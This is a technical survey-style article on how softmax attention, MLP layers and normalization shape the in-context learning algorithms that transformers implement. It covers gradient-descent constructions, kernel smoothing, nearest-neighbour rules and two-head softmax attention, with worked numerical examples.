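# How softmax attention, MLP layers and normalization change the in-context algorithm a transformer learns

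## What is an in-context algorithm, and what do the standard constructions leave out?

In-context learning is the ability of a neural network to perform a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with translation. The prompt pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", then ends with "chien", and the model continues with "dog". Ordinary training fits a model to a dataset by adjusting its weights. Here the dataset is part of the input, so any fitting has to happen in the forward pass, the single run of computation from input to output.

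A trained network's in-context algorithm is the function that maps the prompt's examples and a query to a prediction. Two networks have the same in-context algorithm if they return the same prediction for every prompt, even if their weights are very different.

The best-known account of that rule, developed between 2022 and 2024, is that the network runs gradient descent (the step-by-step error reduction also used to train neural networks) on the examples in the prompt. This is a theorem for one simplified network. But that network lacks several parts that working language models have, and much of the later research examines what happens to the account when those parts are added back.

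### Regression in a prompt

For translation nobody can write down the correct rule, so there is nothing exact to compare the network's rule with. Garg and colleagues therefore replaced words with numbers. To make a prompt they drew a random weight vector w in 20 dimensions, which defines the linear function f(x) = w·x, and then a series of random input vectors. Both came from a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction. The prompt lists inputs and labels in turn and ends with a query:

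(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_k, y_k, x_q), where y_i = w·x_i

The right answer is w·x_q. Each prompt has a new w, so the model has to use the pairs in the prompt to predict well. Training minimized the squared error of the predictions made after zero, one, two and more examples, averaged over such prompts.

The network was a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. After 500,000 training steps of 64 prompts each, its error was close to that of least squares, which finds the linear function with the smallest squared error on the examples. Least squares is the best possible method for this task and recovers w exactly from 20 examples. The transformer's squared error, divided by the dimension, was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

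Garg and colleagues tested whether the network had memorized its training functions. It was trained on 32 million weight vectors, and picking the best of them for each new prompt would still leave an error of about 0.2. A second network, trained on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, did about as well as the original, even though the best of those vectors would leave an error of about 0.5. So the network has learned a general procedure for linear regression.

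One of the baselines that the transformer beat by a wide margin estimates w as the average of the products y_i x_i, then takes the dot product of that average with the query.

### The parts of a transformer block

A transformer maintains a vector h_i for each token i. A token is a fragment of text in a language model, but in the regression experiments it is an input, a label, or the two joined together. Each layer adds its output to h_i, and the running total is called the residual stream.

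Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies each vector by three matrices to get a query q_i = W_Q h_i, a key k_i = W_K h_i and a value v_i = W_V h_i. (This "query" is a vector inside the network, distinct from the query x_q at the end of the prompt.) In the definition that Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, set out, the weight of token j in the output for token i is

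a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d_k) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d_k)

where d_k is the length of the key vectors. The head's output is Σ_j a_ij v_j. This is softmax attention. The exponential makes every weight positive and the denominator makes the weights add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values. Language models also apply a mask, which limits the sum to the current token and earlier ones. Several heads with separate matrices run in parallel, and a projection matrix P for each head maps its output back into the residual stream.

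Linear attention drops the exponential and the denominator and uses the raw dot products as weights:

h_i ← h_i + P Σ_j (q_i·k_j) v_j

Doubling all the keys doubles the output of a linear attention head. A softmax head still outputs a weighted average of the same values, but with more weight on the tokens whose keys best match the query.

After attention comes the MLP layer, a small two-layer network that processes each token separately:

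MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁ h)

Here σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. A common choice is the GELU, σ(z) = (z/2)(1 + erf(z/√2)), where erf is the error function. The GELU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The small transformers in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) have a hidden layer four times as wide as the residual stream.

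The last ingredient is layer normalization, which shifts and rescales a token's vector so that its entries have mean zero and variance one:

LN(h) = (h − mean(h)) / √Var(h)

Implementations usually add a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the centring and divides h by the root mean square of its entries. The original transformer normalized after each addition to the residual stream, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) recounts, while other implementations normalize the input of each part:

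h ← h + Attention(LN(h)), then h ← h + MLP(LN(h))

In this second arrangement, nothing rescales the residual stream itself as it passes through the layers, so many models apply a final normalization just before the output.

### One gradient step from one attention layer

Take N examples and measure the fit of a weight vector w by the loss L(w) = (1/2N) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)². Its gradient is (1/N) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i) x_i. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η leads to w₁ = (η/N) Σ_i y_i x_i. The prediction for the query is then

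ŷ_q = w₁·x_q = (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_q)

Apart from the factor η, this is the weak baseline of Garg and colleagues. It also has the form of linear attention, since it sums the examples' labels, each multiplied by a dot product between two inputs.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, turned the resemblance into an exact construction, meaning a hand-chosen setting of the weights. Each example is a single token (x_i, y_i), and the query is the token (x_q, 0). The matrices W_Q and W_K keep the input part of a token and blank out the label, so the dot product of query and key is x_i·x_q. The matrix W_V blanks out the input and flips the sign of the label, which makes the value (0, −y_i). The projection P multiplies everything by η/N. The layer therefore writes −(η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_q) into the empty label slot of the query token,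 and a final sign flip gives the one-step prediction.

The minus sign matters because the same update also applies to the example tokens, where it turns each label y_j into y_j − w₁·x_j, the part of the label that the first step has not yet fitted. A second layer of the same kind, again summing over the examples only, performs a second gradient step on these remainders, and K layers perform K steps. The layers edit the labels instead of a set of weights, so the vector w₁ itself never appears in the network.

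The construction requires each input and its label to be in one token, whereas Garg's prompts put them in separate tokens. von Oswald and colleagues showed that an earlier attention layer can copy them into one token, and a trained two-layer network appeared to do this. They could only get that network to train with softmax in the first layer, so softmax can help with training.

### The construction on four points

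In a small example, the context is x = −2, −1, 1, 2 with labels y = 2x, and the query is x_q = 3.

| x_i | y_i | x_i·x_q | y_i (x_i·x_q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | −6 | 24 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 |

The last column adds up to 60. With η = 0.4, the factor η/N is 0.1, so the prediction is (0.1)(60) = 6, which is correct. The learned weight is (0.1)(20) = 2, which fits every label in the context exactly, so the layer reduces them all to zero.

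One step is enough here because η = 0.4 is the reciprocal of the mean squared input, 2.5. With η = 0.2, the first layer would reach a weight of 1 and a prediction of 3. The part of the labels left to fit would then be y = x, so a second layer would add 0.5 to the weight and raise the prediction to 4.5.

With η fixed at 0.4, the layer still predicts correctly after some changes to the prompt. If the labels follow y = 5x, it learns a weight of 5. If the rule is y = 2x and the query changes to 30, it returns 60. But if the context inputs double to −4, −2, 2, 4 and the rule stays y = 2x, the learned weight is 8 and the prediction for the query 3 is 24 instead of 6. This happens because the learning rate is fixed in the network's weights and fits only one scale of inputs.

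### What training finds

A trained network need not use a construction just because one exists, so von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on random regression prompts, each with ten examples in ten dimensions, and compared them with the construction at its best learning rate. On 10,000 fresh tasks, the two had identical losses and nearly identical predictions. Their derivatives with respect to the query, which show the linear function each had fitted, were also almost perfectly aligned.

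Even if the trained layer and gradient descent give the same outputs, they could still compute them differently. Stronger evidence came from averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones, after one correction for scale. The averaged network had the same loss as each of the originals. The trained layer also continued to match gradient descent on inputs from a wider range than in training, where both began to fail.

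Trained networks of two and five linear attention layers beat the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues described these networks well with a modified algorithm they call GD++, which takes gradient steps and also transforms the inputs from layer to layer to make the regression problem easier to solve. For the five-layer networks, simple averaging of the weights no longer worked without raising the loss.

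Theorems for the single layer followed in 2023. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) considers Gaussian inputs with equal variance in all directions and noisy labels. It proves that any weights with the lowest possible training loss make the layer output η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_q) for one particular η, which absorbs the 1/N. The version under review for a 2024 conference adds that many settings of the weights reach this optimum and all of them implement the same predictor.

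The ideal predictor for noisy labels is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression requires inverting a matrix built from the examples, but one linear attention layer can only add up products of the examples' entries. The proof shows that the training loss equals, up to a constant, the average squared distance between the layer's fitted weight vector and the ridge solution, and the layer gets closest to that solution by taking one gradient step.

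Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, treated inputs whose variance differs between directions. The optimum is then one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a fixed matrix rescales the gradient direction by direction. If the inputs have variances λ₁, …, λ_d along their principal axes and the training prompts contain n examples, the factor for direction i is

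1 / ( ((n+1)/n) λ_i + (1/n) Σ_k λ_k )

For long prompts this factor approaches 1/λ_i, which evens out the differences in scale between directions. For short prompts the second term makes the step smaller. In one dimension, with variance 2.5 and four examples per training prompt, the factor is 1/3.75, or about 0.27. A layer with this step size would predict 4 in the four-point example, where the correct value is 6. It falls short because it uses one step size for all prompts, and four random inputs often have a mean square far from 2.5.

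The loss is not convex, so training could get stuck before reaching this optimum. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) converges to it when given unlimited training prompts. Their proof requires the weights to start small and the blocks that are zero in the construction to start at zero. They did not prove convergence from other initializations, though von Oswald's experiments suggest that ordinary random ones work too, sometimes after a long plateau in the loss.

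The closed-form predictor's error relative to the best linear predictor shrinks in proportion to 1/M as the test prompt grows to M examples, but an error of order 1/N² remains if the training prompts had length N. The layer from the last example would still output about 4 with a million test examples of variance 2.5. Zhang and colleagues also showed that the layer still works on new tasks and new query distributions but fails when the distribution of the context inputs changes, as in the doubled example above. Training on prompts with varied input distributions did not fix this. Larger nonlinear transformers handled such changes better in their experiments, which is early evidence that the parts this layer lacks, or the added depth, change the algorithm.

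How much should one make of all this agreement? Somewhat less than the phrase "transformers learn gradient descent" suggests. Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, writes the layer's prediction, to a good approximation, as

ŷ_q ≈ x_q·Γ (1/N) Σ_i y_i x_i

with a single matrix Γ to learn. Any multiple of the identity is a plain gradient step, and a general matrix is a preconditioned one in a loose sense. The architecture has all but settled the form of the algorithm before training starts. Mahankali and colleagues found the same rigidity from another side: when the training labels come from a random neural network instead of a linear function, the best single layer still performs one gradient step of linear regression.

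A single step also cannot explain the result of Garg and colleagues. With 20 dimensions and 40 examples, the formula for the optimal step gives an error of 21/61, or about 0.34, while their transformer's error was 0.0006. Their network had 12 layers, so it might have reached this error by taking many steps, but it might also have used a different algorithm that needs the parts the linear model lacks.

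Some findings from the simplified model also hold for transformers with softmax attention and MLP layers. Letey reports that a linear attention layer, given enough data and long contexts, no longer performs better on its training tasks than on new ones once the number of distinct training tasks exceeds the input dimension. A fuller transformer showed a similarly sharp change.

### The missing parts

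The four-point example shows why each omission could matter. The raw dot products in the table are negative for the two examples on the opposite side of zero from the query, and multiplying them by the negative labels correctly raises the prediction. The exponential makes every weight positive, so those labels lower the prediction instead. The denominator turns the sum into an average, so a head that averages the labels −4, −2, 2 and 4 can never return 6.

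Even a milder nonlinearity changes the algorithm. Ahn and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and does not normalize the attention weights. For inputs with equal variance in all directions, and with some of the layer's weights fixed at zero, the best weights have the same form as for linear attention, up to a constant. But the layer then uses only the examples whose dot product with the query has one particular sign, which leaves two of the four rows in the four-point example. It therefore no longer takes a gradient step on the whole prompt, and its prediction is not linear in the query.

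Without an MLP layer, the construction can only return linear functions of the query. If the labels in the example were y = x², the products y_i x_i would cancel and the prediction would be zero for every query. Normalization discards the size of a token's vector, so RMSNorm maps the tokens (1, 2) and (2, 4) to the same vector. Von Oswald and colleagues tested softmax and layer normalization in an appendix, and both made the match with gradient descent worse.

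*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a rival construction that keeps all of these parts, using softmax heads, GELU layers and layer normalization. It shows that one full transformer layer can perform any of four basic operations: copying entries between tokens, multiplying, dividing, and applying a linear map with an offset. Chaining these operations gives one gradient step on one example in a fixed number of layers. This requires a more elaborate arrangement of weights, and von Oswald and colleagues objected that it is unclear whether training ever finds it. Akyürek and colleagues had already limited their claim to what suffices to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm.

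That caveat reflects the difference between expressible and reachable algorithms, which most of the later disputes are about. An algorithm is expressible if some setting of the architecture's weights carries it out, and reachable if ordinary training finds such a setting. For one linear attention layer, von Oswald's construction shows that the one-step predictor is expressible, and the theorem of Zhang and colleagues shows that it is reachable from their starting point. For the full block, Akyürek's construction establishes only expressibility.

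A transformer trained to imitate one algorithm can learn a different one. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), a one-layer transformer learns from a teacher that runs plain gradient descent on a classification problem. The layer converges to normalized gradient descent, which rescales the gradient before taking the step. No choice of weights would let the layer reproduce the teacher exactly, so training produced a related algorithm that the layer could express.

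## When does a softmax head act as a kernel smoother or a nearest-neighbour rule?

Take the one-layer construction, with dot products between inputs as scores and labels as values, and put the softmax back. The prediction for the query becomes

ŷ_q = Σ_i y_i exp(ω x_i·x_q) / Σ_j exp(ω x_j·x_q)

Both sums run over the examples in the prompt, and the result is a weighted average of their labels. The number ω combines the scale of the query and key matrices with the factor 1/√d_k.

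Statisticians have used predictors of this type since the 1960s. A kernel smoother, or Nadaraya–Watson regression, averages the example labels, weighting each by how similar its input is to the query. The bandwidth h controls how quickly the weights fall with distance from the query. With the common Gaussian kernel, the weight of example i is proportional to exp(−|x_i − x_q|² / (2h²)).

### From dot products to distances

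The softmax head uses dot products and the Gaussian kernel uses distances. Expanding the squared distance connects them:

exp(ω x_i·x_q) = exp(ω|x_q|²/2) · exp(ω|x_i|²/2) · exp(−ω|x_i − x_q|²/2)

The first factor is the same for every example, so it cancels in the softmax. If all example inputs have the same length, the second factor cancels too, and the head is then a Gaussian kernel smoother with bandwidth h = 1/√ω.

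*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves et al., 2026) gives this identity for queries and keys of length one, along with the bandwidth implied by the usual factor 1/√d_k, which is d_k^(1/4). For d_k = 64 the bandwidth is about 2.8, while two unit vectors are at most 2 apart, so the largest attention weight can be at most 1.28 times the smallest. A head therefore needs longer query and key vectors to attend sharply, and its learned matrices have to produce them.

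In an example with equal lengths, three inputs lie on the unit circle at 0°, 60° and 180°, with labels 1, 3 and 10, and the query is at 20°.

| ω | Bandwidth | Weights on the three labels | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 4.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.08 | 2.53 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.85, 0.15, 0.00 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00 |

At ω = 0 the head returns the mean of the example labels, whatever the query. As ω grows, it approaches the one-nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the label of the example nearest the query. If another example's squared distance to the query exceeds the nearest example's by δ, its weight relative to the nearest is exp(−ωδ/2), which goes to zero as ω grows.

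The Gaussian shape comes from the exponential, and other ways of turning scores into weights give other kernels. For instance, Santos and colleagues show that averaging the values of the k best-matching keys with equal weights is k-nearest-neighbour regression. Kernel smoothing is also not the only way to describe a softmax head. According to *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a softmax head with unit-length inputs can carry out a step of kernel gradient descent (gradient descent on a function instead of a weight vector) with a step size that depends on the context.

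### The averaging limit on the four-point context

On the context x = −2, −1, 1, 2 with labels y = 2x, a head with ω = 1 and output weight 1 predicts about 3.57 at the query 1.5, where the correct value is 3. At the query 3 it predicts about 3.90, where the correct value is 6. No ω would correct the prediction at 3, because the head outputs a weighted average of the labels and the largest label is 4. An output weight of 1.54 would correct it but raise the prediction at 1.5 to about 5.5.

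These inputs differ in length, so the head is not an exact Gaussian smoother here. The leftover factor exp(ω|x_i|²/2) gives extra weight to long inputs. At the query 1.5, the examples at 1 and 2 are equally far away, yet the head puts 4.5 times as much weight on the example at 2. A Gaussian smoother with the same bandwidth would predict 2.87. The difference does not fade as ω grows, because the example at 2 has the largest dot product with any positive query. In the limit, the head returns 4 even for the query 1, though the example there has label 2.

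With Gaussian inputs, the leftover factor lets the head predict linear labels exactly in the limit of a long prompt. Multiplying a standard Gaussian density by exp(ω x·x_q) shifts its mean to ωx_q and leaves its shape unchanged. With labels y = w·x and an infinitely long prompt, the head therefore returns ω w·x_q, which is linear in the query and exactly right at ω = 1. *Attention-based PCA* (2026) states more generally that, with Gaussian tokens, softmax attention becomes a linear operator as the prompt grows. The head's output still can't exceed the largest label in the prompt, but a long enough prompt contains labels as large as needed. In 20 dimensions, the setting of Garg and colleagues, a standard estimate of effective sample size suggests that a head with ω = 1 needs around e²⁰ examples, or roughly 500 million, to behave linearly. At ordinary prompt lengths, a head this sharp still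 averages locally. Linear behaviour then requires flatter attention, which may be relevant to heads trained on linear regression.

### How training sets the bandwidth

So far ω has been a free parameter. Most theorists who study how training affects ω use the same simplified head. They fix the value matrix so that it copies the label, merge the query and key matrices into a single matrix M with scores x_i·Mx_q, and leave out the MLP layer, normalization and any further layers.

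Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, looked for the M with the lowest training loss. Their training tasks can be quite different functions, but they share a label noise variance σ² and a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how steeply a function can change. A wide attention window averages over many labels, which cancels noise but also includes labels from places where the function has a different value. If every task is a constant function, the best choice is M = 0, which averages all labels equally. If the functions change very quickly, the best head attends only to the nearest example.

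Between these extremes, they proved bounds for inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions and for functions that have one slope on one side of a plane and another slope on the other. The best M is then a multiple ω of the identity. With n examples per prompt, and up to constants that depend on d,

(nL²/σ²)^(1/(d+2)) ≤ ω ≤ (nL²/σ²)^(2/(d+2))

The window thus widens for smoother tasks and noisier labels and narrows for longer prompts. The effect of prompt length is weak in high dimensions. For d = 5, using 100 times as many examples raises the lower bound by a factor of 1.9 and the upper bound by a factor of 3.7.

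The theorem describes the minimizers of the loss but does not establish whether training reaches them, and the evidence on that is experimental. Collins and colleagues trained M with Adam in five dimensions and found that its size grew with L, grew faster with more examples and grew more slowly with more noise. Its size also grew with L for cosine functions and for inputs spread unevenly over the sphere.

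The bandwidth is fixed after training, like the learning rate η in the linear construction. A head trained on functions with L = 1 has a proven error bound on any other function with the same L. In a test with 200 examples per prompt, heads trained on linear functions with an offset, on the two-slope functions and on cosines did about equally well on one another's tasks. For this head, the steepness of the training functions mattered more than their form. On cosines with L = 1, a head trained on the linear functions with L = 1 did well, while heads trained on cosines with L = 0.1 or L = 10 did badly.

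Collins and colleagues also proved that linear attention cannot match softmax attention on the two-slope tasks, because its error is at least of order L² however long the prompt. Much of this error comes from the choice of tasks. Each function includes a random offset between −L and L, which a predictor that is linear in the query cannot represent, and this alone adds L²/3 to the error. On purely linear tasks such as the four-point example, the averaging head has the built-in disadvantage.

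Training can also make M ignore irrelevant input directions. Collins and colleagues proved that when the labels are linear functions of only k of the d input directions, the best M within a bounded set of symmetric matrices is proportional to the projection onto those k directions, so the head measures similarity only along them. The proof covers noiseless labels or prompts with two examples. In experiments with ten dimensions, two relevant directions and slightly noisy labels, trained softmax heads also found the right subspace for quadratic and cosine tasks, but linear attention did not. As *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) also observes, attention differs here from classical Nadaraya–Watson regression because it learns its similarity measure with the help of the labels, whereas Nadaraya–Watson computes similarity only from distances between inputs.

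### A theorem on reaching the nearest-neighbour rule

With noisy labels, the best bandwidth is above zero. Training drives ω to infinity only on a task where the nearest label is always the right answer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) built such a task and proved that gradient descent solves it in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*.

Li and colleagues draw N inputs and a query uniformly from the unit sphere and give the examples uncorrelated labels, such as +1 or −1 chosen by coin flip. The training target is the label of the example closest to the query. All weights start at zero except one large negative entry, which keeps the query token from attending to itself and its empty label slot. Because the sphere looks the same in every direction, M remains a multiple of the identity throughout training, which reduces training to two numbers, ω and the strength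 of the block that stops the query from attending to itself. Although the loss is not convex in these two numbers, they show that both grow without bound, that the block stays larger than ω, and that the loss converges to zero, provided the prompt is long enough relative to √d log d.

This theorem describes the weights that training reaches, whereas the loss-minimizer theorems describe only the weights that minimize the loss. But its training target is defined by the nearest-neighbour rule, so it shows that a softmax head can learn the rule when trained to reproduce it. It gives no reason to expect the rule from training on ordinary functions with noise, where the results of Collins and colleagues favour a wider window.

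Li and colleagues also bound how far the trained head departs from the nearest-neighbour rule on new distributions. The test inputs must still lie on the sphere and the labels must be bounded, but inputs and labels may otherwise depend on one another in any way. The bound depends on the margin δ, which is the gap in squared distance from the query between the nearest example and the closest example with a different label. If δ is fixed and positive, the head's prediction converges to the nearest-neighbour prediction as training continues. With δ = 0.1 and ω = 100, for example, each example with a different label gets less than 1% of the nearest example's weight. For queries near a boundary between labels, the head still blends the labels. The bound does not cover inputs off the sphere, and the four-point context shows what can go wrong there.

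Convergence does not seem to require the special starting point used in the proof. In experiments with 16 to 64 examples in 8 or 16 dimensions, stochastic gradient descent from random weights also converged to the nearest-neighbour rule, though more slowly for longer prompts and higher dimensions. On shifted test data with a margin of 0.1, the error fell much faster than the training loss, because the training data have no such margin.

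### Attention that settles on matching inputs

*In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (Huang, Cheng and Liang, 2023) uses a different simplification that makes training easier to follow. Each input is one of K feature vectors, which are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. The labels are linear, y = w·x, and the prompts are long enough for every feature to appear many times. The scores start at zero, so the head attends to all examples equally at first.

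If the features are equally common, training has two phases. In the first, each feature's score with itself rises quickly while scores between different features hardly change. With ten features, the matching examples start with a tenth of the attention and have about half once their score reaches log 10. In the second phase, this share climbs towards one and the error falls to nearly zero.

If one feature dominates the prompts, queries with that feature converge early, and queries with a rare feature go through four phases. Most of the rare queries' attention initially lands on the dominant feature because it fills so much of the prompt, so gradient descent first lowers the dominant feature's score. When that score has fallen to about −½ log K, the gradient lowering it is so weak that growth in the matching score becomes the main change. The matching score then rises fast, and a slow final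 phase removes the remaining error. Predictions for rare features end up as accurate as those for the dominant one.

Huang and colleagues prove this for gradient descent on M, again with fixed values and no MLP or normalization. Although the tasks are linear regression problems, the trained head finds earlier copies of the query's input and returns their label. This works for weight vectors w that never occurred in training, but it would fail on a query whose feature is missing from the prompt, even when the examples determine w well enough for least squares to predict the label.

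Lookup does not depend on linearity, so the same behaviour should appear for nonlinear tasks, and Li, Duan and Liang (2025) proved that it does in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*. They drop the requirement that features be perpendicular and require only that they lie a distance of order Δ apart. The task functions have Lipschitz constant L and must vary at about that rate between some features, because the head cannot learn from a function that hardly changes. Gradient descent from zero again moves the attention onto the matching feature until that feature's share is close to one.

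The steepness L affects how long training takes here, whereas for Collins and colleagues it set the final window. In this idealized setting, exact copies of the query's input are available and the labels have no noise, so there is no reason to stop at a finite bandwidth. Up to a threshold in L, the number of training steps falls as 1/(L²Δ²), because choosing the wrong example causes a larger error for steeper functions and so produces larger gradients. Above the threshold, training ends with an extra slow phase, and the step bound gains a factor of 1/ε when the target error is of order ε².

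The theorem covers the reduced head, but Li, Duan and Liang ran their experiments on a fuller block with an MLP layer and layer normalization. The predicted phases also appeared in this block on cosine tasks with four features and 100 examples per prompt. The loss approached zero after about 250 passes through the training data for L = 0.1 and about 200 for L = 1.

### Finding a threshold

A softmax head can also average something other than labels. Le, Lok and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context*, study prompts of numbers X_i between 0 and 1, each with the label 1 if X_i lies at or below a hidden threshold α and the label 0 otherwise. The head has to estimate α, and its output is

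Σ_i X_i exp(λY_i + μX_i) / Σ_j exp(λY_j + μX_j)

The labels Y_i now enter the scores, and the inputs are now the values. A large λ gives more weight to examples with label 1, and a large μ gives more weight to large inputs. If both grow in the right ratio, the output approaches the largest input with label 1. With N examples in the prompt, this estimate of the threshold is typically off by about 1/N.

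Gradient descent on λ and μ first corrects their ratio, then slowly raises both. The gradient on μ shrinks as 1/μ³, so μ grows as the fourth root of training time, and halving the error takes about sixteen times as many steps. The proof assumes that μ starts large.

Le and colleagues also bound the error when training data is finite. With m training tasks of n examples each, the error on a new prompt of length N is at most of order 1/min(m, n) + 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. A longer test prompt reduces only the second term, much as in the one-layer linear model. In their experiments with 4,096 examples in the test prompt, raising both m and n from 64 to 512 reduced the error from 0.160 to 0.027.

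This result covers trained weights, but only in a model with two trainable parameters and no MLP layer or normalization. The single head also fails when the threshold is 0, because no example then has label 1 and a sharp head returns a value near 1. Even for thresholds well inside the interval, its average absolute error is twice the best possible, because it uses only one side of the boundary. The optimal estimate is the midpoint between the largest input with label 1 and the smallest with label 0. Two heads with opposite signs could approximate that midpoint, but Le and colleagues leave training such a pair as an open problem.

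### How good a local rule can a transformer express?

Two papers from 2026 examine whether some transformer can attain the minimax rate, the fastest rate at which any method can reduce its worst-case error over a class of functions. For functions of d variables with smoothness α, the squared error can fall as n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of examples. Smoothness up to 1 limits how fast the function changes, and higher values also constrain its derivatives. In one dimension with 1,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the squared error would be about 0.01 for α = 1 and 0.004 for α = 2.

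Earlier work had shown that transformers can approximate Nadaraya–Watson smoothers and reach this rate for α up to 1. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) exploits more smoothness by replacing the local average with a local polynomial, fitted by weighted least squares to the examples near the query. This also removes the averaging limit. A line fitted to the four-point context returns 6 at the query 3, whatever positive weights the examples have. The construction computes the kernel weights and the powers of the inputs, then runs about log n steps of gradient descent on the local fit. It needs on the order of log n parameters, compared with about n for the earlier smoother construction.

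*Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (Seo and Kim, 2026) extends the approach to inputs that lie near many curved surfaces of different dimensions. The transformer first estimates the local direction of the surface and then fits a polynomial along it. For α up to 1, the polynomial is a constant, so the method is again a local average.

Both papers prove that a transformer can express the method they study. They also prove bounds for the network with the lowest training loss, or close to the lowest in Seo and Kim's case. Neither shows that gradient descent finds such a network, and Ching and colleagues explicitly set that question aside. Both constructions use MLP layers and many attention layers but no normalization.

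They also split the computation between attention and MLP layers differently than the single-head results do. Ching and colleagues use linear attention for simplicity and ReLU layers for the nonlinear steps, and note that using softmax instead would require only minor changes. Seo and Kim use softmax only to copy information and take uniform averages, while their MLP layers compute how much each example should count. A transformer with MLP layers can therefore be a local smoother even if none of its attention heads has a narrow window.

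## Can softmax attention still learn gradient descent on linear regression?

The one-step gradient descent predictor sums products of labels and inputs, while a softmax head can only average labels. Von Oswald and colleagues tested how much this matters by training single softmax layers on linear regression. A layer with one head could not reach the loss of one gradient step, and the linear functions it fitted to the prompts were much less similar to gradient descent's than linear attention's were. Tuning the learning rate and initial weights made no significant difference. Adding a second head closed most of the gap in loss and made the fitted functions similar to gradient descent's, though still less similar than linear attention's.

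Von Oswald and colleagues explain how two softmax heads can approximate linear attention. For small scores, exp(z) ≈ 1 + z, so each softmax weight is roughly a constant plus the dot product that linear attention would use. A second head can subtract the constant. They found that the trained weights fit this explanation. When they scaled each head's query-key matrix by its output weight and added the two matrices, the off-diagonal entries cancelled almost perfectly, leaving a matrix close to the diagonal one in the linear construction.

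### Two numbers per head

He, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked out this mechanism in detail in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*. They trained one softmax attention layer, with one to four heads, on prompts of 40 examples in five dimensions. The inputs were standard Gaussian, the weight vectors were scaled so that w·x has variance one, and the label noise had variance 0.1. The model had no MLP layer or normalization, and the query token did not attend to itself. They initialized all matrices randomly and trained for 500,000 steps with Adam.

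The trained matrices turned out to be very simple. In every head, the query-key matrix ignores the labels and compares inputs through a multiple ω of the identity. The value and output matrices pass on only the label, multiplied by a number μ. The prediction of a layer with several heads h is therefore

ŷ_q = Σ_h μ_h · [ Σ_i y_i exp(ω_h x_i·x_q) / Σ_j exp(ω_h x_j·x_q) ]

Each head is the label-averaging head from the previous section with an added output weight. The scale ω can also be negative, and then the head gives the most weight to examples that point away from the query.

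With one head, training ended at ω ≈ 0.52 and μ ≈ 1.42. With two heads, one ended at ω ≈ 0.13 and μ ≈ 3.5, and the other at the same values with negative signs. The four-head model had one positive head, two negative heads whose combined effect matched that of a single negative head, and a fourth head whose weights had shrunk to nearly zero. All the models with two or more heads made nearly the same predictions. Their errors were lower than the one-head model's and closely followed those of one gradient step.

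### How two averages make a gradient step

Take a pair of heads with scales γ and −γ and output weights μ and −μ. If the scores γ x_i·x_q are small, expanding the exponentials to first order gives example i in the positive head a weight of about

(1/N) · (1 + γ (x_i − x̄)·x_q)

where N is the number of examples and x̄ is the mean of their inputs. The mean enters through the softmax denominator. The positive head thus returns the average label plus γ times a sum of label-input products, and the negative head returns the average label minus the same quantity. In the difference, the average label cancels:

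ŷ_q ≈ (2μγ/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i − x̄)·x_q

This is the one-step gradient descent predictor with learning rate η = 2μγ, applied to centred inputs. He et al. call it debiased gradient descent. The second-order terms also cancel, because the terms in even powers of γ are the same in both heads. If η stays fixed, halving γ should therefore cut the remaining error to about a quarter.

The rows below show the convergence for the four-point context x = −2, −1, 1, 2 with y = 2x and a query of 3. The correct learning rate for this context was 0.4, so each row has 2μγ = 0.4.

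| γ | μ | Positive head's average label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.57 | 2.86 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.44 | 4.88 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.41 | 5.66 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.74 | 5.91 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.15 | 6.00 |

The negative head's average is the positive head's with the sign reversed, so the prediction is 2μ times the third column. Each head still returns an average between −4 and 4, but the pair overcomes the averaging limit because a large output weight multiplies the small difference between the two averages. At the query 1.5, where the correct value is 3, the pair with γ = 0.1 returns 2.95, whereas a single head with an output weight large enough for the query 3 was badly wrong.

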